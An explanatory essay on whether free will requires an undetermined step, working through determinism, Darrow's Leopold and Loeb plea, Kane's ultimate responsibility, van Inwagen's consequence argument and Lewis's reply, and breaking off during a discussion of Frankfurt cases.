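# Does free will require an undetermined step between a person's past and their choices?

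## What does it mean to say that the past fixes a choice?

Free will is the control that people ordinarily think they have over their choices. Someone who deliberates assumes that the outcome is up to her, and so do the people who thank or blame her afterwards. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether a choice can be up to a person if earlier events settle later ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), the Stoics held that every choice has determining causes, but that a choice is still up to a person when those causes work through her own view of the options. The Epicureans, who thought that everything consists of atoms, held that atoms can swerve slightly from their usual paths. Readers have often taken the swerve as an attempt to make room for free will, though scholars disagree about that.

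Maya finds a wallet full of cash, thinks about the money and about whoever lost it, and returns it. Her parents had taught her to be honest, and a friend explaining what she did would probably mention them. So the past influenced her choice, but saying that the past *fixed* her choice is a much stronger claim.

### Determinism

Let H be a complete description of the world at some remote time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* uses 100 million years ago, which is comfortably before Maya, her parents or anyone else. Let L be a complete statement of the laws of nature. Determinism is the thesis that H and L together entail every later truth. "Entail" is the logician's word: there is no possible way for H and L to be true and the later truth false. If M is the proposition that Maya returns the wallet, and determinism is true, then

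necessarily, if H and L are both true, M is true.

The claim is only that M cannot be false while H and L are both true. M is not necessary in the way that truths of arithmetic are, because the world could have started differently or had other laws.

An event in the history of a choice is an undetermined step if the earlier state of the world and the laws, L, are consistent both with its happening and with its not happening. The step can be the decision itself or something earlier. For example, it may have been undetermined whether a certain memory would come to Maya's mind as she held the wallet, but once it came, everything else followed inevitably. Her choice would still have an undetermined step in its history.

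H has to describe the whole world, because the parts that seem relevant to a choice may not guarantee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer when the football starts. Seeing the game and feeling thirsty are sufficient causes of his going only if no asteroid is about to hit the house, the phone doesn't ring with tragic news, and so on through an endless list of exceptions. These causes are also so close to Ted that they look like his reasons for wanting a beer, and hardly like a threat to his freedom. The state of the world in 1900 looks more like a threat, and it entails that Ted gets his beer only by entailing everything else that happens as well.

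Maya's upbringing likewise does not entail M, since with the same upbringing and a frightening phone call at the wrong moment, she might have dropped the wallet and run. "My parents made me honest" and "H and L entail what I do" are separate claims that are easy to confuse. The argument that traces a choice back through upbringing and ancestry is persuasive partly because of the first claim, but its strict form depends on the second.

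Determinism could also be false in a way that makes no difference to anyone. The same encyclopedia entry describes a world that runs deterministically except that a particle pops into existence once every thousand years in a region a thousand light years in radius. Determinism is false in that world, but a person whose choices aren't affected by those particles is in the same position as if determinism were true. Similarly, some philosophers take seriously "near determinism", on which chance operates among the smallest particles but all large objects, including people, follow deterministic laws. Whether nature contains undetermined steps where they would matter for choice is an open empirical question.

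### What determinism is not

Determinism concerns what H and L entail, whether or not anyone could ever work it out. People often explain it in terms of prediction, as the French mathematician Laplace did when he described an intelligence that knew every force and every position at one instant and could therefore see the whole future. Later mathematical work showed that no intelligence inside a world like ours could have the computing power to predict its actual future, and the study of chaos showed that even small systems can be unpredictable, because tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Neither result counts against determinism. Conversely, Maya's friends might predict her choices correctly nearly every time in a world where determinism is false.

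Fatalism is the thesis that some things will happen no matter what anyone does. If the wallet Maya found were fated to get back to its owner, it would do so whether she decided to return it, decided to keep it or never picked it up. Under determinism, by contrast, her decision affects what happens. She returns the wallet because she decides to, and if she had decided to keep it, she would have kept it. Nearly all philosophers also reject a more abstract fatalist argument, that because it was already true yesterday that Maya would return the wallet, she had to return it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) identifies the mistake as treating truth as a kind of necessity. There are better arguments than this one for thinking that determinism rules out free will.

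Physicalism, the view that everything including the mind is physical, is also distinct from determinism. Maya might have an immaterial soul that obeys deterministic laws, or she might be entirely physical in a world whose basic laws give only probabilities. So believing in souls is not enough to rule out determinism, and a neuroscientist who finds the physical basis of a decision has not yet shown that anything determined it.

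The oldest confusion is between determinism and the claim that every event has a cause. Before the middle of the twentieth century, most philosophers treated these as the same thesis because they assumed that a cause must guarantee its effect. On that assumption, an undetermined choice has no cause. Much of the older literature on both sides of the free will debate depends on this assumption.

### Causes that leave the outcome open

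In *Causality and Determination*, a 1971 lecture at Cambridge, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe attacked the assumption that if an effect occurs in one case but not in an apparently similar one, there must be some further relevant difference between them. If two Mayas had the same parents, the same wallet and the same thoughts, down to the last detail, and one returned the wallet while the other kept it, most people would feel that something must have differed. Anscombe granted that looking for a difference is often good method, and that some causes necessitate their effects, but she denied that there must always be a difference to find. She noted that "sufficient condition" sounds like "enough", and that one can still ask whether there might have been enough to make something happen and yet it didn't.

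Donald Davidson kept the link between causes and laws. In *Causal Relations*, he argued that when one event causes another, there must be a law covering the two under some description, even if nobody knows what it is. *Causality and determination, powers and agency* (Mulder, Müller and colleagues, 2022), a survey of work on Anscombe's lecture, reports Helen Steward's reading that Anscombe removed the grounds for supposing that causation always involves necessity, but did not prove that it never does. Removing those grounds is enough here, because if a cause can leave its effect open, an undetermined choice need not be uncaused.

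One event can cause another without making it certain. Beebee (2013), in *Free Will*, gives the example of the Chernobyl accident of 1986, which caused people to fall ill with radiation sickness that year. It did so through radioactive decay, and as far as physicists know, the moment at which a given atom decays is a matter of chance. So under the laws of nature, there was an extremely small chance that almost none of the released atoms would decay in 1986 and that nobody would fall ill.

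Theories of probabilistic causation give this idea a general form. Hitchcock (2002), in *Probabilistic Causation*, describes their central idea as being that causes change the probabilities of their effects, usually by raising them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that given everything about the world up to the moment of Maya's decision, the laws give a 0.9 chance that she returns the wallet and a 0.1 chance that she keeps it. Suppose also that if her parents had taught her nothing about honesty, and all else had been equal, the chance of her returning it would have been 0.4. Her upbringing raised the probability from 0.4 to 0.9, so it is among the causes of what she did. So are her thoughts about the owner, if they raised it too. Yet the outcome was open, since the same past could have led to her keeping the wallet.

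These numbers are chances in the world, not measures of ignorance. If a dealer shuffles a pack, the probability that the top card is an ace is 1 in 13 for someone who hasn't looked, even though the card already is an ace or it isn't. Similarly, a friend who puts the chance of Maya being honest at 90 per cent may only be guessing about something that H and L have settled. In the example, however, the chance is 0.9 because no further fact, hidden or otherwise, settles which way she goes. By this definition, her choice would still be undetermined if the chance were 0.999.

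### Alternatives and source

People who want free will may want to have alternatives, to be the source of their actions, or both. A person has alternatives when there are different things they are able to choose or do at a given moment. They are the source of an action when it comes from them in the way that makes it their own. Timpe (2018), in *Leeway vs. Sourcehood Conceptions of Free Will*, traces both ideas through the recent literature. He quotes Peter van Inwagen, who equated free will with having alternatives: "to be able to have acted otherwise is to have free will". Derk Pereboom instead emphasized how the person actually produces the action.

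Beebee describes a case similar to Maya's that helps separate the two ideas. Wally finds a wallet and hands it in at the police station without even considering keeping it, because his upbringing made him that sort of person. One complaint is that Wally deserves no credit because, given his character, he could not have done anything else. Beebee finds this hard to believe, because it would mean that Wally would have earned some praise if his parents had done a slightly worse job. A defender of alternatives can answer that Wally needed them earlier, while his character was forming. The other complaint grants that Wally acted from his character but asks where that character came from. That leads back to his parents, and then to theirs, so Wally himself never seems to be responsible. This complaint is about the source of his choice, and it applies equally to Maya, although she did stop to think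 about the money.

Having alternatives does not by itself make a person the source of an action. As Timpe notes, saying what could have happened instead does not explain why the actual event happened. He also argues that, on the view that determinism rules out free will, being the source of an action may require having alternatives, because a person who originates an undetermined action had some alternative to it, at that time or earlier.

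Whether free will requires an undetermined step is mainly a question about source. If having an alternative means being able to do something else while H and L stay exactly as they are, then alternatives require an undetermined step by definition, and the only dispute is whether "able" should mean that. But no definition of source makes it obvious whether a choice that follows from the distant past can still come from Maya.

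Both ideas are tied to moral responsibility, which differs from free will. Free will is a kind of control. Being morally responsible, in the sense most common in this debate, means deserving praise or blame for what one did. Many philosophers require this desert to be "basic", meaning that the person deserves the response simply because of what she did and how she understood it, and not because praising or blaming her will have good effects. Philosophers usually hold that responsibility requires free will because nobody deserves praise or blame for an action that was not up to her. Some writers go further and define free will as whatever control responsibility requires. This definition makes judgments about praise and blame the main evidence about free will, which is how most of the literature uses them, but it also hides some possible positions. John Martin Fischer, for example, holds that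 determinism would take away the control needed for free will but leave a weaker kind that is enough for responsibility.

### The positions

Compatibilism is the view that people could have free will even if determinism were true. Compatibilists need not believe that determinism is true, and many have no opinion. Incompatibilism is the view that free will is possible, but only if determinism is false. Libertarianism, which is unrelated to the political view of the same name, is incompatibilism plus the claim that people do have free will. Impossibilism is the view that no human being could have free will, whether or not determinism is true.

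Some philosophers count impossibilists as incompatibilists, because if free will is impossible everywhere then it is impossible in deterministic worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on incompatibilism treats the two positions as separate. This is clearly better for a question about undetermined steps, because an incompatibilist thinks it matters to whether Maya has free will that the past left her choice open, while an impossibilist thinks she lacks free will either way. Many recent authors call themselves compatibilists or incompatibilists about moral responsibility, which is a separate debate and can have a different answer.

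Sensible people on all sides agree that an undetermined step is not enough by itself. Beebee imagines a thief with a tiny coin in her head that settles by chance whether she steals a car or goes to the cinema. If Maya had such a coin, with heads for returning the wallet and tails for keeping it, her choice would be undetermined, but she would have no more control over it than she had without the coin, and apparently less. So suppose instead that Maya is sane, that nobody is threatening her, and that she acts for reasons she understands and would stand by. Is an undetermined step somewhere in the history of her choice also necessary for her to return the wallet of her own free will? And if there is such a step, at whatever point would help her most, is it sufficient when combined with these other conditions?

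## Why might a choice that comes from ancestry and upbringing not be one's own?

People who think that free will needs an undetermined step often begin by tracing a choice back to things the person had no part in. A famous example comes from a murder case. In May 1924, Richard Loeb, 18, and Nathan Leopold, 19, both from wealthy families, kidnapped and killed a 14-year-old boy, Robert Franks, in Chicago. They confessed and pleaded guilty, so the judge, John Caverly, only had to decide the sentence, which could be death.

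### Darrow's plea

In *Plea for Leopold and Loeb*, their lawyer, Clarence Darrow (1924), asked the judge to let them live but did not ask for their release. He said that even the people closest to them thought they should be permanently isolated from society. Singh, in *Clarence Darrow, "Plea for Leopold and Loeb"*, describes how Darrow shifted the blame from his clients to their upbringing, the prosecutors and the legal system. Darrow edited the speech for publication after the trial, according to Voices of Democracy's *Bibliographic List of Sources*, so the printed version may differ from what the judge heard.

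Loeb grew up under a strict governess who made him study serious books. At night he secretly read detective stories, which Darrow thought had given him the idea of committing a perfect crime. Loeb had arranged none of this. "He was not his own father; he was not his own mother," Darrow said, and he did not make himself. Darrow argued that the crime came either from some ancestor or from Loeb's training after birth, so any responsibility lay further back than Loeb.

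Darrow saw that going further back does not turn up anyone else to blame. Leopold had taken literally the philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche's idea of a superman who stands above ordinary morality. Darrow first suggested that the universities that taught Nietzsche, and even Nietzsche's publisher, were more to blame than Leopold. Then he said that he didn't really blame the universities. If he could settle the blame on somebody else, he would wonder why that person had acted as they did, and would "move it back another peg". A governess has ancestors and teachers too, so if this reasoning excuses Loeb, it also excuses everyone who shaped him.

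Caverly sentenced both men to life imprisonment for the murder and 99 years for the kidnapping. Darrow got the result he wanted, but not because of his argument about the defendants' backgrounds. *The Loeb-Leopold Murder of Franks in Chicago, May 21, 1924*, a criminology journal's record of the case, includes the judge's explanation. He accepted that the defendants were abnormal and that normal boys would not have committed the crime. But he thought a similar study of other accused people would probably reveal abnormalities too, so he considered this a matter for legislators. He said that neither his court nor the science of the time could "predicate ultimate responsibility for human acts", and he found nothing in the offenders' backgrounds to reduce the sentence. He was swayed mainly by their age, which Darrow had argued as a separate ground.

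John Wigmore, a former president of the American Institute of Criminal Law and Criminology, complained in the same journal that the defence psychiatrists' reasoning was "sheer Determinism" and would apply to everyone who had ever committed a deliberate crime. He answered that punishment exists to protect society and does not depend on moral blame, just as a gardener can cut down a weed without blaming it. This may reassure people who worry that Darrow's reasoning would empty the prisons, but it doesn't show that Loeb deserved his punishment. A weed doesn't deserve anything, so Wigmore concedes Darrow's point about desert by making the comparison.

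### What would it take to make oneself?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incompatibilism reduces the plea to a short argument. Applied to Loeb, it is:

1. Unless Loeb made himself, in the sense of causing himself to have the character he has, he is not responsible for his crime.
2. Loeb did not make himself.
3. Therefore, Loeb is not responsible for his crime.

Darrow also argued that his clients had diseased minds, but these premises don't depend on disease, duress or any other ordinary excuse, or on anything else special about Loeb. Maya, who returned the wallet, didn't choose her parents either, so by the same reasoning she deserves no credit for being honest.

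The premises don't include determinism either. Darrow told the judge that there are no accidents in nature, but he also called life "a series of infinite chances", and his conclusion about Loeb doesn't depend on which is right. Suppose that an undetermined radioactive decay altered a gene in the egg from which Loeb grew, and that this made him callous. The state of the world before the decay did not fix his character, but he still had no hand in making himself. To make himself from scratch, he would have had to choose a character before he had any character to choose with. It is hard to see how any discovery in physics could make that possible. Galen Strawson, a British philosopher, has turned this thought into a careful argument for impossibilism. If responsibility requires making oneself from scratch, an undetermined step does not help make anyone responsible.

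In an ordinary sense, though, people make themselves all the time. A cook makes dinner without making the vegetables, and people similarly train themselves, drop habits and take up new causes. In this sense, it is far from obvious that Loeb had no part in making himself, and determinism would not have prevented it.

So Darrow needs a requirement that is stronger than ordinary self-improvement but weaker than self-creation from nothing. The encyclopedia entry suggests an argument a philosopher might offer him. We are responsible for what we do only if we have at least some control over how we became the people we are. That requires control over the choices through which we shaped ourselves, and we control those choices only if we cause them and nothing else causes us to make them. The last step comes from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who compared a person who acts to a "prime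 mover unmoved", the traditional description of God. This requirement is demanding, but it isn't obviously impossible in the way that making oneself from scratch is.

### The origination argument

With this demand in place of Darrow's, the argument becomes one about determinism. This is the origination argument:

1. People act freely only if they are the ultimate source of at least some of their choices.
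2. If determinism is true, events and circumstances outside people's control ultimately cause everything they do.
3. If events and circumstances outside people's control ultimately cause everything they do, then nobody is the ultimate source of any choice.
4. So if determinism is true, nobody is the ultimate source of any choice.
5. So if determinism is true, nobody ever acts freely.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the first three premises.

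Premise 2 almost follows from determinism. Determinism is a thesis about what the past and the laws entail, so a claim about causes needs two further assumptions. One is that a deterministic world contains causes. The other is that causation is transitive, meaning that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Some philosophers doubt that causation is transitive. A falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking keeps him alive, but it sounds wrong to say that the boulder caused him to survive. I don't think examples like this matter much here.

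A defender of the argument does not need transitivity, because it is enough that each cause of Maya's choice has a sufficient cause of its own, until the chain reaches causes outside her life.

Because of the word "ultimately", premise 2 means only that the chain of causes does not begin with Maya. It can be true even if her thoughts about the owner caused her to return the wallet, and even if she would have acted differently had she thought differently.

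Premise 3 is true by the definition of "ultimate source" if "cause" means "wholly produce", because an ultimate source does not owe its part in the action *wholly* to things outside the person. Under determinism, outside causes would wholly produce a choice, since they would leave no other choice possible. But suppose that Maya's upbringing raised the probability of her returning the wallet to 0.9 and nothing settled the rest. Then things outside her were among the causes of her choice, but they did not wholly produce it. Some incompatibilists also require the person to be a first cause, with nothing else even partly causing her to choose. An undetermined step would not be enough to meet that requirement, since a choice that Maya's reasons made probable would still have causes that go back beyond her.

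The main dispute is about premise 1. Compatibilists say that a choice can be Maya's own because she understood what she was doing, weighed reasons she cared about, and acted on them. They add that the past caused her to be this way without controlling her. Many also argue that premise 1 would rule out free will even if determinism were false, because an event that nothing settled seems no more hers than one the past settled. Showing that determinism is true would not help establish premise 1, because the premise is only about what freedom requires.

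### Ultimate responsibility

Robert Kane gives the best-known modern defence of premise 1. In *Free Will And The Dialectic Of Selfhood*, Kane (2009) looks back on four decades of work on the view that people must be ultimately responsible for forming their own wills, meaning their characters and purposes. He accepts that many kinds of freedom worth wanting are compatible with determinism, including freedom from coercion, addiction and political oppression. But he thinks people also want to be the ultimate creators of some of their own purposes.

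In his essay *Free Will*, Kane imagines a young man on trial for a robbery in which he beat his victim to death. At first the people in the courtroom feel only anger towards him. Then, day after day, they hear about the neglect, sexual abuse and bad role models that shaped him. Some, but not all, of their anger shifts to the people who mistreated him. They wonder whether he had any part in becoming this sort of person. According to Kane, the answer seems to depend on whether those influences entirely determined what he became or left something for him to be responsible for.

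The example is persuasive, but possibly for a different reason. If determinism is true, a happy childhood determines a person's character as completely as a terrible one, yet hearing about a happy childhood doesn't usually make people less angry. Loeb's parents were, by Darrow's account, kind and good, and neither Caverly nor Wigmore thought his background excused him. Perhaps the young man's history matters because abuse can damage someone's ability to understand and control what he does. Compatibilists can accept that as an excuse. Kane must also claim that, even if the young man's abilities were intact, he would lack ultimate responsibility if his history completely determined what he did.

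Kane holds that to be ultimately responsible for an action, a person must be responsible for any condition, cause or motive that is sufficient for the action to occur. Suppose Maya's honest character and her situation were together sufficient for her to return the wallet. To be ultimately responsible for returning it, she must be at least partly responsible for her honesty through things she voluntarily did earlier. If her character at the time was sufficient for her to do those things, she must be partly responsible for that character too.

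This series cannot go back for ever, because Maya has not been alive for ever. At some point it reaches either a sufficient cause that she had no part in, or an action that had no sufficient cause. If it reaches a sufficient cause that she had no part in, she isn't ultimately responsible for anything that followed from it, including returning the wallet. So if she is ultimately responsible, there must be an undetermined action somewhere in the history of what she did. Kane calls such actions "self-forming actions", and they can still have causes as long as those causes leave the outcome open.

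Ultimate responsibility therefore doesn't require every choice to be undetermined. In another essay, *Free Will*, Kane discusses an example that the philosopher Daniel Dennett used against the idea that responsibility requires alternatives. When Martin Luther broke with the Church in Rome, he said that he could "do no other". Dennett supposed that this was literally true and pointed out that Luther was still taking full responsibility. Kane agrees that Luther could have been ultimately responsible even if his act was determined, but only if his own earlier struggles and choices had helped to make him someone who could do no other. The same goes for Wally, who handed in a wallet without considering keeping it. The act was his own in Kane's sense if he had helped to form his honesty through earlier undetermined choices, but not if his parents and circumstances had settled it completely.

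This is much less than Darrow demanded. Maya needs only to have played some part in becoming who she is, even if she started with genes, parents and a language that she did not choose. The regress argument shows that if Maya is ultimately responsible for anything, then some of her actions had no sufficient cause, but it does not show that she is responsible for those actions. An action with no sufficient cause passes Kane's test automatically, since there is no sufficient cause for her to be responsible for. A random muscle twitch would pass for the same reason, so something more is needed to make an action hers.

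### When would the undetermined step have to happen?

A libertarian who thinks that people are entirely part of nature can hold that Maya's returning the wallet is not her own act if causes from before she existed wholly account for it. The same libertarian can accept that the act is not her own if chance intervenes just before it, so that what she does has nothing to do with her beliefs and aims. On this view, the causal origins of her act should therefore lie within her lifetime, before she has made up her mind.

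On this view, Maya's state of mind can determine what she does, as long as things outside her did not wholly determine her state of mind. When she has clear reasons and thinks rationally, her action may follow almost inevitably from her aims. She is still free because it was not inevitable that she would have those aims.

One might object that this leaves her basic aims without a full explanation. If asked why she returned the wallet, she can say that the owner would miss it, and she can perhaps say why that matters to her, but eventually she will run out of reasons. Libertarians reply that she would also run out of reasons if determinism were true. A deterministic chain goes back further, but to things like genes and weather, which caused her aims without being her reasons for having them. This is a fair reply to the complaint that an undetermined step would deprive her of reasons she would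 otherwise have had, but it does not show that the step would give her any more control.

Compatibilists can agree that chance should not come between Maya's decision and what she does. In an example from Kane, an assassin aims at a prime minister, but an undetermined twitch in his arm makes him hit an aide instead. Kane then imagines a world full of such accidents, in which God has fixed everyone's motives and purposes in advance. People there sometimes do something other than what they were trying to do, and whether they do is undetermined, but they have no more free will than they would have without the twitches. Compatibilists reject the other requirement, that the origins of an act must not all lie before the person's birth. This is premise 1 of the origination argument, with birth as the cutoff.

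An undetermined step can make Maya an ultimate source only if it occurs in something that she herself does or thinks, at an age when she can take part in forming her own aims. Suppose that when she was six, an undetermined event in a machine decided which school she went to, and a teacher there made her honest. Her honesty would not trace back wholly to causes from before she was born, but it would still have come to her from outside.

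The undetermined step must also be part of the history of the act. An undetermined choice between two flavours of ice cream would not make her ultimately responsible for returning the wallet if it had no effect on her honesty. The step must also not override a conclusion she has already reached. If she has concluded that she should return the wallet, a chance event that makes her keep it takes control away from her. If she is still torn, an undetermined choice does not override any conclusion, because she hasn't reached one.

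Suppose that at sixteen Maya broke a window at school and someone else got the blame. She wanted to own up but also to stay out of trouble, and the past and the laws of nature left open which she would do. She owned up, which helped make her honest, and years later her honesty made it certain that she would return the wallet. This history meets every requirement so far. But with exactly the same past and thoughts, she could have kept quiet at sixteen and grown into someone who keeps the wallets she finds. An incompatibilist still has to explain how Maya controlled which of these two lives she went on to lead.

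## If no one has a choice about the distant past, does anyone have a choice now?

The consequence argument is about whether a person had alternatives, such as whether Maya was able to keep the wallet she returned, while the origination argument is about where a choice comes from. If determinism is true, her returning the wallet is a consequence of the laws of nature and events long before her birth. Neither the laws nor those events are up to her, so what follows from them doesn't seem to be up to her either.

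Peter van Inwagen gave this argument its best-known form. He recalls in *Thinking about Free Will* that it occurred to him in 1965, when a fellow graduate student told him that most philosophers thought free will and determinism were compatible. He had trouble publishing it because journal referees believed its conclusion was already known to be false. It appeared in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975).

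Van Inwagen imagines Alice, a prisoner in a deterministic world who will not escape but is supposedly able to. A future in which she escapes would have to break off abruptly from the actual past, have a different past all the way back to the Big Bang, or have different laws. Van Inwagen thinks it obvious that Alice cannot bring about any such future. If he is right, Maya could not have kept the wallet in a deterministic world, because that would have required one of the same three things.

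### The seven lines

A formal version, from van Inwagen's 1983 book *An Essay on Free Will*, makes it easier to see where a compatibilist might object. As before, H describes the whole world at a time before there were any people, L states the laws of nature, and M is the proposition that Maya returns the wallet. The argument also needs three symbols:

- □p means that p is logically necessary, so that it could not possibly have been false.
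- p → q means "if p, then q".
- Np means "p, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p".

The argument uses two rules. By rule Alpha, if p is necessary (□p), then no one has a choice about p (Np). For example, 317 is necessarily prime, so no one has a choice about whether it is prime. By rule Beta, if no one has a choice about p (Np), and no one has a choice about whether q follows if p is true (N(p → q)), then no one has a choice about q (Nq).

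Now assume that determinism is true.

1. □((H & L) → M). It is impossible for the past and the laws to be as they are and for Maya not to return the wallet. This follows from determinism.
2. □(H → (L → M)). Necessarily, if the past is as H describes, then if the laws are L, Maya returns the wallet. This is line 1 rearranged.
3. N(H → (L → M)). No one has a choice about the connection in line 2. This follows by Alpha.
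4. NH. No one has, or ever had, a choice about what the world was like before there were people. This is a premise.
5. N(L → M). No one has a choice about whether Maya returns the wallet if the laws are L. This follows from lines 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. NL. No one has a choice about the laws of nature. This is the other premise.
7. NM. Maya returns the wallet, and no one, including Maya, has or ever had a choice about it. This follows from lines 5 and 6 by Beta.

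Any other truth could replace M, so if the argument works, no one in a deterministic world ever has a choice about anything.

Line 7 means only that Maya has no choice about M, not that M is a necessary truth, so van Inwagen is not repeating the fatalist's mistake. But he has to rely on Beta to reach this conclusion.

Beta looks hard to deny. In a textbook chapter, *The Powers of Rational Beings* (2009), van Inwagen illustrates a similar principle with dinosaurs. No one can do anything about the fact that the last dinosaur died long before van Inwagen was born, or about the fact that if it did, he has never seen a living one. So no one can do anything about the fact that he has never seen a living one. But no one's deliberation comes between the dinosaurs' death and his never having seen one, whereas Maya's deliberation comes between H and M. *A timid response to the consequence argument*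 (2023) objects more generally that examples that don't assume the point at issue give too little support to the principle behind the argument.

Compatibilists at first attacked Beta by explaining what it means to be able to do something. Suppose "Maya was able to keep the wallet" means "if she had tried to keep it, she would have kept it". If she had tried to change the distant past or the laws, she would have failed, so lines 4 and 6 are true. But if she had tried to keep the wallet, she would have succeeded, even if it was determined that she wouldn't try. So line 7 is false, and Beta must be invalid. This account of ability is doubtful, though, because someone with a terrible fear of dogs might be unable to bring herself to try to stroke one, even though she would succeed if she tried. Incompatibilists replied that Beta was more plausible than any such account, and even compatibilists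 could not agree on a better one.

### The coin that no one tosses

Beta, as van Inwagen first stated it, is invalid for a different reason, unrelated to compatibilism. Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, sets out Thomas McKay and David Johnson's 1996 proof. They showed that Alpha and Beta together imply a principle called agglomeration, which says that if no one has a choice about p, and no one has a choice about q, then no one has a choice about "p and q".

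The derivation starts from the logical truth that if p is true, then if q is true, "p and q" is true. By Alpha, no one has a choice about this truth. If no one has a choice about p, then by Beta no one has a choice about the fact that if q is true, "p and q" is true. And if no one has a choice about q, then by Beta again no one has a choice about "p and q".

But agglomeration is false. Suppose Maya has a fair coin that no one ever tosses, although she could have tossed it. The coin does not land heads, and no one had a choice about that, because no one could have made it land heads. The same is true of tails. Yet Maya had a choice about whether it landed neither heads nor tails, since she could have tossed it. Alpha seems undeniable, so Beta must be invalid. Van Inwagen conceded this in 2000.

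The coin example reveals a gap in the argument. A compatibilist could accept that no one has a choice about H and that no one has a choice about L, but still hold that Maya could have done something that would have required H or L to be false. The example doesn't show that she could have kept the wallet, because an invalid argument can still have a true conclusion.

Van Inwagen repaired the argument by replacing N with a stronger operator, N\*. N\*p means that p is true and no one is, or ever was, able to do anything such that, if they did it, p *might* be false. If Maya had tossed the coin, it might have landed heads, so N\* does not apply to the coin's not landing heads, and the counterexample no longer works. His textbook explains a similarly strong idea in ordinary language. A person who doesn't know the combination of a safe may say that she can't do anything about the document inside,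 but she could have opened the safe with a lucky guess. But no amount of luck or knowledge would let her do anything about the distant past.

Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield suggested in 1998 that van Inwagen could keep N and replace Beta with a more cautious rule. By their Beta 2, Np and □(p → q) together imply Nq. The second thing now has to follow from the first as a matter of necessity. David Widerker had proposed a rule of this form in 1987. The coin is no threat to it, since a coin's not landing heads doesn't entail that it lands neither heads nor tails. The argument now needs only three lines:

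1. N(H & L). No one has a choice about whether the past and the laws are both as they are.
2. □((H & L) → M). This follows from determinism.
3. So NM, by Beta 2.

The new first premise covers the past and the laws together, which closes the gap that the coin revealed.

After his first rule failed, van Inwagen was much less confident that the revised one was valid. Hausmann argues that van Inwagen should be more confident, because the revised rule follows from standard principles for reasoning about what would have happened. Roughly, suppose that p and "if p, then q" would both still be true whatever anyone did, of all the things they are able to do. Then q would still be true whatever anyone did. This seems right, so a compatibilist who accepts those principles has to reject a premise. Hausmann's paper does not settle whether the premises are true.

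### Would Maya have had to break a law?

David Lewis gave the most influential reply in 1981. He treated the argument as an attempt to show that compatibilism has an absurd consequence. Suppose determinism is true and Maya returned the wallet but was able to keep it. If she had kept it, either the past or the laws of nature would have been different. So a compatibilist seems to have to say that she had the power to change the past or the laws, which no one has.

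Lewis answered that this confuses two abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on incompatibilism explains the distinction, which comes to this in Maya's case:

- She was able to do something such that, if she had done it, the past or the laws would have been different.
- She was able to do something such that, if she had done it, she would thereby have *caused* the past or the laws to be different.

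The second ability would be incredible, but a compatibilist only has to say that Maya had the first.

To see how they differ, suppose Maya had kept the wallet. On Lewis's theory, the past would have been exactly the same until shortly before her decision. Then something would have happened that the actual laws rule out, perhaps a slightly different pattern of firing in her brain, and this would have led her to keep it. The laws would have been very slightly different, to allow that event. But the event would have come before her decision, so her decision would not have caused it. Other philosophers think we should hold the laws fixed when we imagine what would have happened. On their view, if Maya had kept the wallet, every earlier moment since the Big Bang would have differed in some way, but she would not have caused those differences either.

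Lewis's distinction creates a problem for the repaired argument. If having no choice about something means being unable to cause it to be false, then plausibly no one has a choice about H and L. But Beta 2 may then fail, because Maya might have been able to make M false by keeping the wallet, without causing H or L to be false. If N\* replaces N, the reasoning is valid, but a compatibilist can reject the premise about H and L by holding that Maya was able to keep the wallet and that, if she had, H or L would have been false.

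An incompatibilist can doubt even the first of Lewis's two abilities. A pianist locked in an empty cell still has the skill to play, but in an important sense she can't play there, because there is no piano. Similarly, Maya may have had every skill needed to keep a wallet, but if the past and the laws guaranteed that she wouldn't use it, perhaps she couldn't have kept this one. Compatibilists reply that the missing piano would stop the pianist if she tried to play, whereas nothing would have stopped Maya if she had decided to keep the wallet.

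Compatibilists can also explain why the past seems fixed. Even in a deterministic world, causes come before their effects, so nothing Maya does now can affect what has already happened, while much of the future depends on what she decides. It doesn't follow that people can do only what is consistent with every fact about the past. Incompatibilists need that stronger principle, but anyone who accepts it has nearly accepted incompatibilism already. Lewis's reply therefore successfully defends compatibilism against the charge of absurdity, but it doesn't establish that Maya could have kept the wallet.

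Perhaps the two sides mean different things by "able". What a person can do often depends on which facts a speaker is holding fixed. An Estonian who could easily learn Finnish can speak it in one sense, but can't work as an interpreter today. Compatibilists might be holding fixed only some facts about Maya and her surroundings, while incompatibilists hold fixed the entire past and all the laws. Van Inwagen rejects this explanation. He says that both sides mean what ordinary people mean when they are deciding what to do and believe that each of several options is open to them, so either he or Lewis is wrong.

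### A world without a distant past

H has to describe a time before there were any agents. If it described last Tuesday, line 4 would be in doubt, because people made choices that day, and the argument can't simply assume that none of them had a choice about how it went.

Joseph Campbell objected in 2007 that, in Yamaguchi's summary, the argument presupposes a remote past without human beings, and it is contingent whether there was one. In a deterministic world that begins with an adult, Adam, already in it, no time comes before all agents, so no description of that world's past can serve as H. If incompatibilism is the claim that free will is impossible in *every* deterministic world, the argument doesn't prove it.

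This is a fair point about what the argument proves, but it doesn't show that Adam is free. It also doesn't support the claim that Maya had a choice, since her world existed long before there were people. Incompatibilists can restrict their conclusion to people like her and lose very little.

### Jones and Black

Until 1969, both sides of the free will debate generally assumed that someone is morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. So anyone defending responsibility under determinism first had to explain how a determined person could have done otherwise. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt tried to make that explanation unnecessary.

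Suppose Jones must either resign as chairman or lie to the members. Unknown to him, a man named Black wants him to lie and can control his brain. Black is watching, and if Jones were about to decide to resign, Black would make him decide to lie instead. But Jones thinks it over and decides to lie for his own reasons, so Black does nothing.

Jones seems as responsible for lying as if Black had stayed at home. Yet he apparently could not have done anything else, because Black would have prevented it. If both are true, responsibility doesn't require alternatives.

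The example convinced most compatibilists but not most incompatibilists. One problem is how Black could know in time what Jones will do. Suppose Jones always frowns shortly before he decides to lie, and Black relies on this. If the frown and the circumstances make the decision inevitable, an incompatibilist won't agree that Jones is responsible for it. If they don't make it inevitable, Jones could frown and then decide to resign, and Black would be too late to prevent that decision. Widerker, Carl Ginet and Robert Kane argued that something remains up to Jones.

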